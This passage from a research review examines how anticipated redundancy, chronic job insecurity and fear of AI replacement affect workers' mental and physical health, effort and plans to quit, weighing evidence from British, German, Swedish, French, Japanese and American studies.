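After the sale, everyone in the agency lost their original job, and the buyer, Tarmac, took on fewer than 10% of the study's participants. *Employment status and health after privatisation in white collar civil servants* (Ferrie, Martikainen and colleagues, 2001) compared four groups of former staff eighteen months after the sale. Those who had found new jobs but felt insecure in them were about as distressed as the unemployed. Both groups were considerably more distressed than people in secure new jobs, and had about twice the odds of seeing a doctor four or more times a year. People who had stopped work and did not want another job, and so had no job to lose or look for, were no more distressed than those in secure jobs, although they had more long-standing illness. Financial strain explained only 9% of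 the link between unemployment and distress. The comparison between secure and insecure jobs is weaker evidence than the earlier comparisons, because gloomier people may call the same job insecure.

Some of the harm seems to go away when the threat does. The WHO book describes a study of journalists whose psychological symptoms eased once they were no longer threatened with redundancy. But in a later analysis of Whitehall II, *Effects of chronic job insecurity and change in job security*, Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues found that civil servants who regained their security did not fully recover.

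### British redundancies between 2010 and 2019

Miele (2024), in *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss*, used a much larger survey of about 40,000 people in Britain each year. He compared 1,479 people who lost a job through redundancy with about 111,000 who stayed in work. In British law, a redundancy happens when an employer closes, shuts a section or no longer needs a particular kind of work. The law bars employers from choosing people for redundancy because of their health, so poor health is unlikely to have caused the job losses.

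In every other round, interviewers asked people how likely they were to lose their job in the next twelve months. Among those who later lost their job, about 20% answered "likely" or "very likely" up to two years before the redundancy, and 43% did at the last interview before it.

Most of these people had probably not received a formal redundancy letter. British law requires up to 12 weeks' notice, and the last interview could be at any time in the year before redundancy. Even if everyone received the full 12 weeks and redundancies were spread evenly over the year, only 23% (12 weeks out of 52) would have been under notice at that interview. The rest of the 43% must have relied on rumours, bad results or what they saw at work. This makes Miele's findings more relevant to AI than a study of people with redundancy letters would be.

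Miele measured mental health with six questions about the past four weeks, scored from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, and counted a score below 36 as severe distress. He estimated the effect of expecting the loss with difference-in-differences, the same calculation as in the example of sickness days. Two years before the redundancy, 10% of those who would see it coming were in severe distress. If this share rose to 22% at the last interview, while among similar workers who kept their jobs it rose from 10% to 11%, the effect would be (22 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 11 percentage points. The 10% starting point and the 11-point effect are Miele's results, and the other figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

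People who did not expect to lose their job showed no increase in distress. Among everyone who lost a job, whether they expected it or not, distress rose by 3 points. This is lower than the 11-point increase mainly because it averages in the people who did not expect the loss. If distress rises by 11 points for the 43% who expected the loss and not at all for the other 57%, the average rise is 0.43 × 11, or 4.7 points. That is more than 3, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

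The 3-point estimate is more trustworthy than the 11-point one, though less informative. A person who becomes depressed for some other reason may also start to think their job is at risk, which would inflate the 11-point estimate. This problem cannot affect the 3-point estimate, because Miele calculated it without using people's expectations. He also repeated the comparison for earlier years, when nobody should yet have been worried, and found no significant difference between the groups. The results were similar when he compared people with others who would lose their jobs three or more years later.

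The distress was greatest among the middle-aged and people with high incomes, degrees or mortgages, as the theories would predict, since they had more to lose. It was also greater in industries and areas with more vacancies per unemployed person. Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt's formula predicts the opposite, because a worker who can easily find another job is less powerless.

Miele found no sign that the wait harmed the mental health of workers' partners, but the wait may harm unborn children. Kyle Carlson's 2015 study *Fear itself* found that low birth weight was more common in places with more closure announcements. Birth weight is not a survey answer, so this result cannot come from gloomy people reporting worse health. However, the result describes whole areas, and a place where many firms are about to close may already have other problems that affect pregnancies.

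### Is the wait worse than the loss?

*Unemployment and hair cortisol as a biomarker of chronic stress* (2022) followed people who all had insecure jobs at the start, taking hair samples every three months. Hair grows about a centimetre a month and stores cortisol, so a few centimetres record a person's levels of the stress hormone over several months. Both cortisol and self-reported stress were highest at the first measurement, before some participants lost their jobs and others kept them. The researchers concluded that looming unemployment is more stressful than unemployment itself. But they had no samples from before the jobs became insecure, so, like Kasl and Cobb, they could not compare the wait with normal life.

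Mandal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about 6,781 Americans who were aged 45 to 65 in 1992. They reported that, among workers aged 55 to 65, expecting to lose a job was as significant a predictor of depression as losing one. The Danish study *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* rejects this result because Mandal and colleagues chose their final statistical model after seeing preliminary results from the same data. Even without that problem, two equally significant effects can differ greatly in size.

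Miele's figures don't settle the question. Among people who became unemployed after their redundancy, severe distress was 7 points higher than expected at the first interview afterwards, and the increase disappeared within another year or two. That is less than the 11-point increase among people who saw the loss coming, but more than the 2-point increase in the same unemployed group before the loss, when many of them did not expect it. The period before a job loss seems to be about as bad as unemployment for people who expect the loss, and harmless for others.

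Many studies of job loss compare people's health after a redundancy with their health in the year before, which understates the damage if their health was already worse that year. Studies that use medical records can make the opposite mistake, because harm from waiting to lose a job may not be recorded until after the job loss, when it looks like harm from unemployment. Miele cites research in which workers who kept their jobs through cuts started psychotherapy about 6 months later and received psychiatric diagnoses about 18 months later.

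### The costs and benefits of early notice

People who know they are going to lose their job can look for another one before it ends. About half of the people in Miele's study moved to a new job without becoming unemployed. The others lost about 29 hours of work a week and just over £2,000 a month in pay in the first year. After allowing for differences between the two groups, Miele estimated that moving in time would have prevented 22 of those lost hours and £1,428 of that lost pay, or 70% to 75% of the losses, and all of the distress that followed the redundancy. People who moved had better mental health than before, perhaps because they were more satisfied with their new jobs.

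This estimate depends on whether Miele allowed for the right differences. The people who moved started with higher pay, and more of them were married or had mortgages. They also worked where there were more vacancies, and Miele used the vacancies to estimate the effect of moving on people who could not have moved without them. If the people who moved had also become better connected or better at interviews in ways the survey did not record, the true benefit is smaller.

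The 70% is also the benefit of moving in time, which a warning does not guarantee. People who expected to lose their job were only 10 percentage points more likely to avoid unemployment than people who did not expect to. If the expectation accounts for all of that difference, it was worth an average of about £143 a month (10% of £1,428) in the first year and prevented severe distress after the redundancy in about 1 person in 100. Before the redundancy, 11 in 100 suffered severe distress. The financial benefit lasts longer than the distress, since people who had not moved in time were still earning £400 a month less three years later. But a warning of this kind, usually a rumour, seems to have done more harm than good to mental health.

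Under notice laws, workers who have heard rumours of redundancy get a letter with the date their jobs will end. Most rich countries have such laws, but in 2019 the maximum notice period was 60 days in the United States, where some workers were owed none, 12 weeks in Britain, seven months in Germany and a year in Sweden. British employers can also end a job at once and pay wages for the notice period instead. Miele argues that lawmakers should consider the distress that notice causes as well as the jobs that people find before their old ones end, since earlier notice does not leave every worker better off.

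Longer notice would probably affect two groups of workers differently. Those who already expect the redundancy are distressed anyway, and a letter gives them certainty, a date and a reason to start applying. Those who suspect nothing would suffer some distress they would otherwise have avoided, but would also gain the most time. Whether longer notice is worthwhile depends on how many of them use that time to find work. Miele cites a 2023 study by Cederlöf and colleagues that found longer notice increases the share of workers who go straight into a new job. In his own data, people who moved to a new job in time had been just as distressed beforehand as people who did not, so the distress does not seem to have stopped them from looking.

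None of this helps Irene in January, because no law requires her employer to tell her that it is testing software that might replace her. A forecast that AI will take over claims handling within ten years worries her without giving her a date by which she needs to find another job.

Employers could try to reduce any distress that notice causes. Probst and Jiang tested ways to do this in a laboratory experiment in which students imagined being the manager Kris Buford and read his layoff notice. The students' skin response rose from 0.07 to 0.36 as they read the notice, compared with a rise from 0.12 to 0.23 in a small group that read about a flu outbreak. Heart rate rose by only about 1.5 beats a minute, no more than in the flu group. During a five-minute writing exercise, the skin response fell from 0.42 to 0.13 among students who wrote about their feelings, and from 0.31 to 0.12 among those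 who planned a job search. Probst and Jiang concluded that employers should deal with emotions before offering help with CVs.

The figures give little support for that advice. The two groups finished at almost the same level, and the students who wrote about their feelings dropped more mainly because they started higher. No group sat for five minutes without writing, so the students might have calmed down just as quickly on their own.

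Better evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Spera, Buhrfeind and Pennebaker, which Probst and Jiang describe. At a firm that helped people find new work, 41 unemployed professionals were randomly assigned to write about either their deepest thoughts and feelings on the layoff or their job search, for 20 minutes a day for five days. Eight months later, 53% of those who wrote about their feelings had full-time jobs, compared with 24% of those who wrote about their job search and 14% of 22 others who wrote nothing. The first group had made no more calls and sent no more letters than the rest, so they may have come across better in interviews. But all the participants had already lost their jobs, and each writing group had about 20 people, so the difference between the two groups was about five people.

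## Years of job insecurity compared with unemployment

The British workers who saw a redundancy coming lost the job or moved to another fairly soon. Worry about AI may last much longer. If Irene believes a forecast that software will settle insurance claims by 2036, she could worry for ten years and still have her job. To find out how such long worry affects people, researchers have to follow the same workers for many years, including those who never lose a job.

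### Comparing people with themselves

Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025), in *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity*, used 84,219 sets of answers from 12,624 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. Each person took part for at least nine years between 2002 and 2020. Every year, those in work said whether they were very, somewhat or not at all concerned about their job security, and the researchers counted the first two answers as job insecurity. The question measured worry rather than how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs. Every second year, participants also answered twelve questions about their health, which the researchers turned into a mental and a physical score from 0 to 100. The average was about 69 for both.

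Mikucka and colleagues compared each person's worried years with the same person's calm ones. With some terms left out, their equation for mental health is:

health = own level − 1.92 × W − 4.62 × U − 0.39 × N + 0.0166 × N² + other factors + chance

- "Own level" is a separate number for each person. It absorbs everything about them that stays the same over the years, such as their upbringing or a permanently gloomy outlook.
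- W is 1 in a year when the person worries about their job and 0 in other years. U does the same for unemployment.
- N is the number of yearly interviews so far, including the current one, at which the person has reported worry. N never goes down, so any harm it measures remains after the worry stops. The N² term allows each further worried year to do less harm than the one before. The researchers print its coefficient rounded to 0.02, but 0.0166 is the value that fits their predictions.
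- "Other factors" include age, recessions, job changes and earlier unemployment.

Suppose Irene's own level is 70 and she has never worried about her job. The equation predicts a level of 67.7 in her first worried year. If the worry is gone a year later, it predicts 69.6, still slightly below 70. If she had become unemployed instead of worried, it would have predicted about 65.

These effects are modest. A typical person's score lies about 15 points from the average, so current worry lowers the score by about an eighth of that distance and unemployment by nearly a third. The results for physical health were similar: worry lowered scores by 1.57 points and unemployment by 3.18.

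### A smaller harm to many more people

For the person concerned, unemployment was more than twice as bad as worry. But people were worried in 39% of the observations and unemployed in only 5%. Multiplying each loss by its frequency gives the average loss across the whole sample:

- worry: 1.92 × 0.3946 = 0.76 points
- unemployment: 4.62 × 0.0504 = 0.23 points

By this measure, job insecurity did about three times as much damage to the whole group's mental health as unemployment did. Unemployment would have had to make up 16% of the observations to do the same damage.

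The sum assumes that a point counts the same whoever loses it, so five workers who each lose 1.92 points count for slightly more than two who each lose 4.62. Anyone who thinks severe distress is worse than the same number of points spread across more people will give unemployment more weight. The sum also assumes that the sample had a normal amount of unemployment, although people who answer a survey for nine years or more probably have steadier jobs than most. It leaves out lost pay. Most importantly, it assumes that worry caused all of the 1.92-point difference.

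The sum does not imply that fearing for a job is as bad as losing it, although some researchers have argued that it is. In 2016 Kim and von dem Knesebeck combined 20 studies that followed people over time and recorded depressive symptoms. Across the 14 studies that compared unemployed people with employed people, the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.19 times as high among the unemployed. Across the other six, which compared insecure workers with secure ones, the odds were 1.29 times as high among the insecure. They concluded that job insecurity might be as harmful as unemployment, or slightly more so.

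The Danish researchers who rejected Mandal's similar claim also criticised this one in *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*. Some of the six studies counted workers as insecure if they thought they would probably lose their job, and others if they worried about losing it. Worry is already a reaction to stress, so it unsurprisingly predicts depression. People can also feel insecure in a safe job. The objection to measuring worry also applies to the German study, whose question was about worry.

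The two odds ratios also have different baselines. The unemployed were compared with all employed people, many of whom were insecure themselves, which makes unemployment look less harmful. In the German data, about 46% of the employed observations were of worried workers, so the average employed person scored about 0.9 points below a secure one. Measured against all employed people, the drop associated with unemployment would be about 3.7 points instead of 4.62. A later review cited by the Danish researchers found that unemployed women had 1.62 times the odds of depression of employed women, and unemployed men 2.27 times those of employed men, so the ranking of insecurity and unemployment depends heavily on which studies a reviewer combines.

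The Danish researchers then measured job insecurity by contract type instead of by how workers felt. They used national registers to follow, for up to five years, 10,265 people on fixed-term contracts and 7,926 unemployed people who were looking for work. They published their method before linking the employment data to the health records, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. The fixed-term workers started taking psychiatric drugs at 0.98 times the rate of the unemployed and received psychiatric hospital treatment at 0.93 times the rate. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the researchers had expected the fixed-term workers to do better.

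This looks like support for the claim they had criticised, but there are other explanations. The main analysis recorded each person's situation only once, so somebody who was unemployed at the interview and found a permanent job three months later still counted as unemployed. Some of the fixed-term workers had probably been unemployed before, or became unemployed later. In another Danish sample, only 31% of fixed-term workers worried about unemployment, compared with 16% of permanent employees, so worry can't fully explain any harm that such contracts do.

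### What remains after the worry ends

In the German study, 80% of people worried about their job at least once and half did so at four or more interviews. When the worry stopped, their health improved at once and then stayed slightly below its old level. The lasting loss grew with the number of worried years:

| Interviews at which the person was worried | Lasting loss in mental health (points) | Lasting loss in physical health (points) | Mental loss in years of normal ageing |
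|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

The last column compares the loss with the decline that always-secure workers experienced as they aged. After four years of worry, the lasting loss in mental health was about two thirds of the 1.92 points that a person loses while worried, and after fourteen years it was larger than that. Worry reported at four interviews could come from a single episode, such as a merger that dragged on for four years.

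The loss averaged 0.32 points a year over the first four worried years and only 0.09 a year over the next ten. Mikucka and colleagues suggest that people may get used to insecurity. But the flattening is partly a product of the equation, whose squared term means the loss has to stop growing at some point. Here the loss peaks at about twelve worried years and then shrinks slightly, which is hard to believe. Only 5% of people reached fourteen worried years, so the figure for the first four is more reliable. The loss from unemployment did not clearly flatten.

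The lasting losses also add to the total harm from worry. People had reported worry 3.07 times on average, and the square of that number averaged 21.9, so the average lasting loss was 0.39 × 3.07 − 0.0166 × 21.9, or about 0.8 points. The same calculation for unemployment gives about 0.2 points.

Another German study found that the damage may fade. Barrech, Baumert and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of job insecurity on long-term self-rated health*, used a survey that asked workers around Augsburg in the 1980s or 1990s whether they sometimes worried about keeping their job, then asked about their health in 2009. Those who had worried 14 years earlier had 1.58 times the odds of poor health, after adjustment for their initial health. For workers questioned 19 years earlier the figure was 1.20, which chance could explain, and for those questioned 24 years earlier there was no difference. These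 were three separate groups, though, and each worker was asked about job worries only once, so nobody knows how often they worried in between. Both studies suggest that the effect of worry can outlast the worry by years.

### Whether illness causes the worry

If depression makes someone worry about their job, the German equation still counts the depression as an effect of the worry.

Lindberg, Rajaleid and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, used questionnaires that 14,827 Swedish workers answered every two years from 2010 to 2020. They tested whether worry about losing a job predicted depressive symptoms two years later, and whether symptoms predicted worry over the same interval. Both estimates allowed for how workers had already scored on the outcome. The results are standardised, so 0.1 means that a worker one standard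 deviation higher on the first measure was later a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the second. In this type of study, researchers regard 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large.

| Group | Worry to later depression | Depression to later worry |
|---|---|---|
| Women up to 35 | 0.106 | 0.063 (not significant) |
| Men up to 35 | 0.111 | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Women over 35 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
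| Men over 35 | 0.047 | 0.109 |

Among older workers, depression predicted worry about twice as strongly as worry predicted depression. Among younger workers, only the path from worry to depression was statistically significant. Depression may still affect how secure young people feel, because the study had only 965 younger women and 634 younger men, against more than 14,000 older workers. The estimate for younger women (0.063) is also close to the one for older women (0.077). Worry was followed by more than twice as much depression in younger workers as in older ones. Younger workers have smaller savings and less experience to offer another employer, and they are also the workers whose employment has weakened most in AI-exposed occupations.

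The Swedish results suggest that some of the 1.92-point loss in Germany comes from illness causing worry, especially since the average age there was 44. How much is unclear. By a rough calculation, current worry would do less total harm than unemployment only if the true loss from worry were below 0.59 points, because 0.59 × 0.3946 is 0.23. Illness or some other cause would then have to account for more than two thirds of the estimate for worry and none of the estimate for unemployment, which is unlikely because illness also makes people lose their jobs.

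Low mood can also make people answer questionnaires more negatively. Ferrie and colleagues adjusted for civil servants' general tendency towards negative feelings, and their results hardly changed. But they had measured that tendency years earlier, so a passing low mood could still have affected the answers. Medical records are a better safeguard against this bias.

### Heart disease, blood pressure and memory

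The largest body of such evidence is on heart disease. *Perceived job insecurity as a risk factor for incident coronary heart disease* (Virtanen, Nyberg and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies from Europe and the United States, covering 174,438 people who had no heart disease at the start. Over an average of about ten years, 1,892 of them developed it. Workers who felt insecure in their jobs were 1.32 times as likely to develop it as workers of the same age who felt secure.

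However, poorer people are more likely to have insecure jobs and to get heart disease for other reasons. When Virtanen and colleagues allowed for social position, smoking, drinking, weight, exercise, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, the relative risk fell to 1.19, with a range of uncertainty from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.42 (a 42% higher risk). About 11 people in 1,000 developed heart disease during the studies, so a 19% increase would mean about two more cases per 1,000 workers over ten years.

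The adjusted figure could be too high, because a single question about social position cannot capture everything that makes poverty unhealthy, and some of the remaining 19% may still come from poverty. It could also be too low. If insecurity raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes heart disease, adjusting for blood pressure removes part of the real effect.

Latza, Rossnagel and colleagues (2015), in *Association of perceived job insecurity with ischemic heart disease and antihypertensive medication*, followed 12,559 Danish employees through hospital, death and prescription registers. They updated their information on job insecurity up to three times, whereas most earlier studies had asked about it only once. Their adjusted relative risk for heart disease was still also 1.19, and with only 561 cases the increase could easily have been due to chance. The result for blood pressure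 drugs was clearer because far more people took them. Insecure workers were 1.18 times as likely to start on these drugs (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.31). Some of that increase may be because insecure workers visited the doctor more often, since many people have high blood pressure without knowing it.

According to Kivimäki and Kawachi (2015), in *Work Stress as a Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease*, no one has tested the link between job insecurity and cardiovascular disease with an experiment. The closest they describe is a Finnish study of 22,400 employees who kept their jobs when their organisations cut staff. After major cuts, deaths from heart disease and strokes were twice as common as where there had been no cuts, and five times as common in the first four years. But there were only 79 deaths, and people who stay after large cuts often have more work as well as more fear of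 losing their jobs. The review *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases* describes the evidence that job insecurity causes heart disease as "limited", and the evidence for strokes as inadequate because the only study found no effect.

The evidence on memory is weaker still. Yu, Langa and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Perceived Job Insecurity With Subsequent Memory Function and Decline*, studied 9,538 workers aged 55 or over in England and the United States. Interviewers read out ten nouns and asked people to repeat them immediately and again five minutes later. The average score was 11.2 out of 20. Workers who agreed that their job security was poor scored 0.11 standard deviations lower than others of similar background. After the researchers allowed for education, occupation, wealth, health and depression, the gap fell to 0.04 standard deviations, or about an eighth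 of a word.

Over the next ten years, the insecure workers' memory declined no faster than anyone else's. If insecurity were gradually damaging their memory, the gap should have grown. Earlier years of insecurity may already have done the damage, but a small, constant gap would also appear if people with slightly poorer memories ended up in less secure jobs.

### Who suffers more

In the German panel, job insecurity did much more harm to people with less education, both while they were worried and afterwards. In Britain, however, Miele found that distress before a redundancy was greatest among people with degrees and high incomes. Both findings may be right, because the studies covered different situations. Miele studied people who were about to lose their jobs, and those with the best jobs had the most to lose. Most of the Germans were only somewhat worried, and for them it may have mattered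 more whether they had savings and could find other work. A third study, of older workers in 16 countries, found no difference by education. It is therefore unclear whether fear of AI, which threatens many graduate jobs, would do most harm to graduates.

If Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt were right that powerlessness makes a threat worse, being able to find another job should help. Latza and colleagues found that workers who feared unemployment and doubted they could find another job were 1.27 times as likely to start on blood pressure drugs as workers who did not fear unemployment. Workers who feared unemployment but were confident of finding another job were 1.19 times as likely. The difference between the two groups is in the expected direction, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

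*Job insecurity and health* (László, Pikhart and colleagues, 2010) found no clear evidence that insecurity does less harm in countries that support the unemployed well. It covered 23,245 workers aged 45 to 70 in 16 countries. Overall, insecure workers had 1.39 times the odds of poor self-rated health that secure workers had. The figure was 1.00 in Sweden, 1.80 in Denmark and 2.00 in Germany, which all have strong welfare states, and 1.27 in Russia. The differences between countries were no larger than chance would produce. The study questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether insecurity or poor health came first, and some of the national samples were too small to detect anything but a large difference.

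Virtanen and colleagues found no clear difference in the risk of heart disease between types of welfare state, or between countries with high and low unemployment. In Yu and colleagues' study, the memory gap was larger in the United States than in England, which has a stronger safety net, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for wealth, education and occupation.

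By contrast, a review by Paul and Moser, which the Danish researchers cite, combined more than 300 studies from 26 countries and found that unemployment itself was less closely linked to poor mental health where unemployment protection was stronger. One possible reason is that benefits replace some of the pay that unemployed people have lost, while workers still waiting to find out whether they will lose their jobs receive no benefits.

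## Distress, effort and plans to leave among workers who fear AI

The long-running studies of job insecurity asked workers whether they feared for their jobs, but rarely why. A German worker could be "very concerned" because of a merger, a recession or a quarrel with the boss. Research on robots and AI focuses on workers who fear losing their jobs to machines. Some of it also covers how hard these workers work and whether they plan to leave.

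### Robots in German factories

Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024), in *Are they coming for us?*, used mental health scores from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the household survey that Mikucka and colleagues also used. They matched workers in 14 manufacturing sectors with the number of robots in their sector from 2002 to 2018. Workers' mental health was worse where there were more robots per worker. The effect was especially severe among workers who were close to retirement, in low-skilled occupations or in routine jobs, and was similar for men and women.

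The estimated effect of robots on mental health is small. In a 2019 version of their paper, Abeliansky and Beulmann found that a 10% rise in robots per worker was associated with a fall in mental health of 0.59% of a standard deviation. Doubling the number of robots per worker would lower mental health by roughly 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, depending on whether each extra robot has less effect than the last. That is a third to a half of the gap that Mikucka and colleagues found between a person's worried and calm years. But it is an average over everyone in the sector, including people who were not worried about robots.

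The researchers used mediation analysis to measure how much of the effect comes from fear. They estimated how much robots raise workers' worry about their jobs and how much that worry lowers mental health, then multiplied the two. For example, if doubling the number of robots made 10 more workers in every 100 worry, and worry lowered each one's mental health by 0.13 standard deviations, fear would explain a fall of 0.013 standard deviations in average mental health. Any further fall would have another cause. In the actual data, job worry was one of the two main ways robots lowered mental health. The other was a lower sense of achievement, which WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024) attributes to a weaker connection between people's own work and the finished product. A guarantee against redundancy would remove the worry about jobs but would not restore the sense of achievement.

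Another study, *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety*, found that robots had no significant effect on German workers' mental health. One study can easily miss an effect this small even if another detects it. The paper did find more mental health problems in American areas with more robots, but those areas include people who had already lost their jobs.

### Routine jobs in France

Blasco, Rochut and Rouland (2024), in *Displaced or depressed?*, looked at individual workers' tasks rather than the robots in their industry. They studied 13,544 French employees whom the labour ministry surveyed in both 2013 and 2016. They called a job automatable if it was repetitive, had a set pace and left the worker little say in how to do it. About 19% of the employees had such a job. The share was 59% among checkout assistants and under 1% among teachers.

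In 2016, 15.8% of workers in automatable jobs had symptoms of major depression or an anxiety disorder, 7.8 points more than other workers. Much of that gap had other causes, since people in automatable jobs had less education and worse working hours, and had been in poorer health three years earlier. Blasco and colleagues compared each of these workers with similar people in other jobs, matched on factors including past health, income, occupation and working conditions. The gap fell to 3.2 points, so about 12.6% of these workers would have had symptoms anyway.

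When the researchers also matched people on fear of losing the job, fear of an unwanted move within the firm and an expected change in skills, the gap fell again, to 2.5 points. By this estimate, worry about the future accounts for a little over a fifth of the harm. In the private sector, workers in automatable jobs were over 10 points more likely than other workers to fear losing their job, but the difference was less than 2 points in the public sector, where dismissals are rare.

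The other four fifths may have little to do with automation. A job with a set pace and no discretion is unpleasant whether or not a machine could do it. The gap was 7.7 points among workers with unhelpful or unappreciative managers and 1.2 among the rest. When Blasco and colleagues counted only occupations to which Frey and Osborne had given at least a 10% chance of computerisation, the gap was 1.7 points. The study is good evidence that routine, closely controlled work goes with poor mental health, but weaker evidence that the prospect of being replaced is the reason.

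### Why fear might lower effort

Fear could also change how hard people work, and Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, explain how with a model that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. Employers cannot watch everybody all the time, so a worker can choose to slack and risk dismissal. Effort is tiring, and in the model people make it only if the job is worth keeping. That requires:

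w ≥ rV + e × (r + b + π + q) / q

- w is yearly pay, and e is what a year of effort costs the worker, expressed in money.
- q is the yearly chance that the employer catches a slacker and dismisses them.
- b is the yearly chance of losing the job for ordinary reasons, and π is the extra chance that the worker expects from AI.
- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, and rV is the value of being unemployed, expressed as a yearly income.

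Suppose that for Irene rV is £18,000, e is £3,000, r is 5%, b is 10% and q is 50%. Before she hears about the software, π is zero, and the lowest salary at which she works hard is £18,000 + £3,000 × 0.65 / 0.5, or £21,900. If she then puts the chance that AI will replace her at 20% a year, that salary rises to £23,100. On £22,500 she works hard before the rumour but slacks after it, because she now thinks she is more likely to lose the job even if she works hard. The company would have to raise her pay by £600 to prevent this.

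The result assumes that AI replaces hard workers and slackers alike, and that the value of being unemployed stays the same. If the company keeps its best claims handlers, Irene has a new reason to work harder. So far, workers in exposed occupations have taken longer to find new jobs but have not lost jobs faster, which lowers rV in the formula and leaves π unchanged. If rV fell to £16,000, Irene would work hard for as little as £19,900. The model therefore predicts that fear of being replaced reduces effort, while fear of a long job search afterwards increases it. Most people who worry about AI probably have both fears.

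### Japanese workers who use AI

Yamada and colleagues tested the model with an online survey in Japan from December 2025 to February 2026. Respondents rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they were anxious about AI replacing their job. Of the 9,117 workers analyzed, 47% strongly disagreed and 17% agreed at least somewhat.

Anxious people may differ from calm ones in many ways, so the researchers used an instrument, the International Labour Organization's index of how far generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation. Workers in occupations with higher scores were more anxious, and the researchers attributed the differences in their motivation and health to that anxiety.

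The table compares workers who somewhat agreed that they were anxious with those who strongly disagreed. Differences are in standard deviations of the part of each outcome that the model does not explain.

| Age | Workers | Engagement with work | Wish to quit | Psychological distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,117 | −1.51 | +1.50 | +0.47 (not significant) |
| Up to 35 | 4,234 | −1.78 | +1.75 | +1.71 |
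| 36 to 55 | 3,521 | −1.54 | −1.26 | +0.94 (not significant) |
| 56 and over | 1,362 | −1.64 | +2.01 | −0.76 (not significant) |

Workers who were more anxious about AI were less engaged at every age, and they found their jobs less meaningful. Anxiety clearly harmed mental health only among the young. It made younger and older workers want to leave, but middle-aged workers want to stay. Yamada and colleagues suggest that middle-aged employees have the most to lose by leaving, because Japanese firms reward long service, while the young have time to change direction and older workers can retire early.

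The researchers also measured "quiet quitting", or doing only the minimum the job requires. The model predicts that anxiety will increase it, but anxiety had no significant effect. They suggest that slacking is risky for workers who have few other options and might be the first to lose their jobs. That is plausible, and it contradicts the assumption that AI replaces all workers alike.

### Can occupational exposure isolate fear?

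These effects are too large to take at face value. As a check, Yamada and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler linear method and estimated that each step on the seven-point anxiety scale lowered engagement by 2.12 points. At that rate, a worker who moved from the bottom of the scale to the top would lose 12.7 points, but engagement runs from 3 to 12, so the largest possible loss is 9.

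The estimate is this large because occupational exposure changes anxiety only slightly. A worker whose occupation scores one standard deviation higher for AI exposure is only about 0.11 steps more anxious, and about 0.23 points less engaged. Dividing 0.23 by 0.11 gives the 2.12. As with imports and votes, this is correct only if exposure affects engagement through fear alone. If invoice clerks are less engaged than nurses because their work is less absorbing, that difference is wrongly attributed to fear and multiplied by about nine.

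*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared 754 occupations and found that those more exposed to AI scored lower on a combined measure of dull, dirty and dangerous work, although the differences shrank after adjustment for physical demands and other characteristics. Easier working conditions could hide some of the harm of fearing AI, while less meaningful work would make that harm look worse than it is. Yamada and colleagues adjusted for education, income, hours and type of employment, but could not adjust for broad occupation.

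Another problem is that the survey put its detailed AI questions only to people who had used AI, which excluded 51% of respondents. Warehouse workers who have tried AI may be unusually curious or ambitious, while office workers who have tried it are more typical of their coworkers. Comparing the two groups could make exposed workers look less engaged even if nobody feared AI.

Some results also change with the method:

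- Engagement fell with anxiety in every version for the whole sample.
- The effect on plans to quit disappeared in the linear analysis with the ILO index, which did find more quiet quitting.
- Distress rose significantly in the whole sample only when the researchers replaced the ILO index with a Japanese one, which also covers robots.

The age pattern also calls for caution. For middle-aged workers, the effect of anxiety on plans to quit changed sign, and so did the model's estimate of how unmeasured traits link anxiety to quitting. These two estimates can offset each other in this sort of model, and the data may not be enough to separate them. The problem is clearer for the self-employed. Anxiety seemed to raise their engagement and reduce their wish to quit, but occupational exposure did not predict anxiety in either case. Those estimates therefore depend on the assumed shape of the statistical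 distributions, an approach that Yamada and colleagues describe as fragile.

The studies also differ on age. The harm was greatest near retirement in the German study, between 30 and 49 in the French one, and under 36 in the Japanese one. All three findings may be right, because the studies covered different countries and technologies, but they don't establish which age group suffers most from fear of AI.

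### The same American workers when afraid and unafraid

Gallup's panel avoids the problem of comparing clerks with nurses, because it interviews the same American workers repeatedly. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, used four waves from 2023 to early 2026. In the latest, about 19% thought AI or other technology was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. He compared each worker's answers when they thought this with their answers when they did not:

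| When the worker thought the job was at risk | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

These figures are far more believable than the Japanese ones. The drop in engagement is less than a seventh of the Japanese estimate, and the change in burnout is close in size to the German panel result, where worry lowered mental health by an eighth of a standard deviation. As in that panel, a bad year could still explain some of the difference. A worker who gets an unpleasant new manager may become less engaged and also start to expect the company to replace them with software.

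People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as those who used it a few times a month or year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 points. Using AI often does not seem to reassure people, perhaps because frequent users see how much of their work it can do. Workers who are already afraid may also take up AI to make themselves harder to replace.

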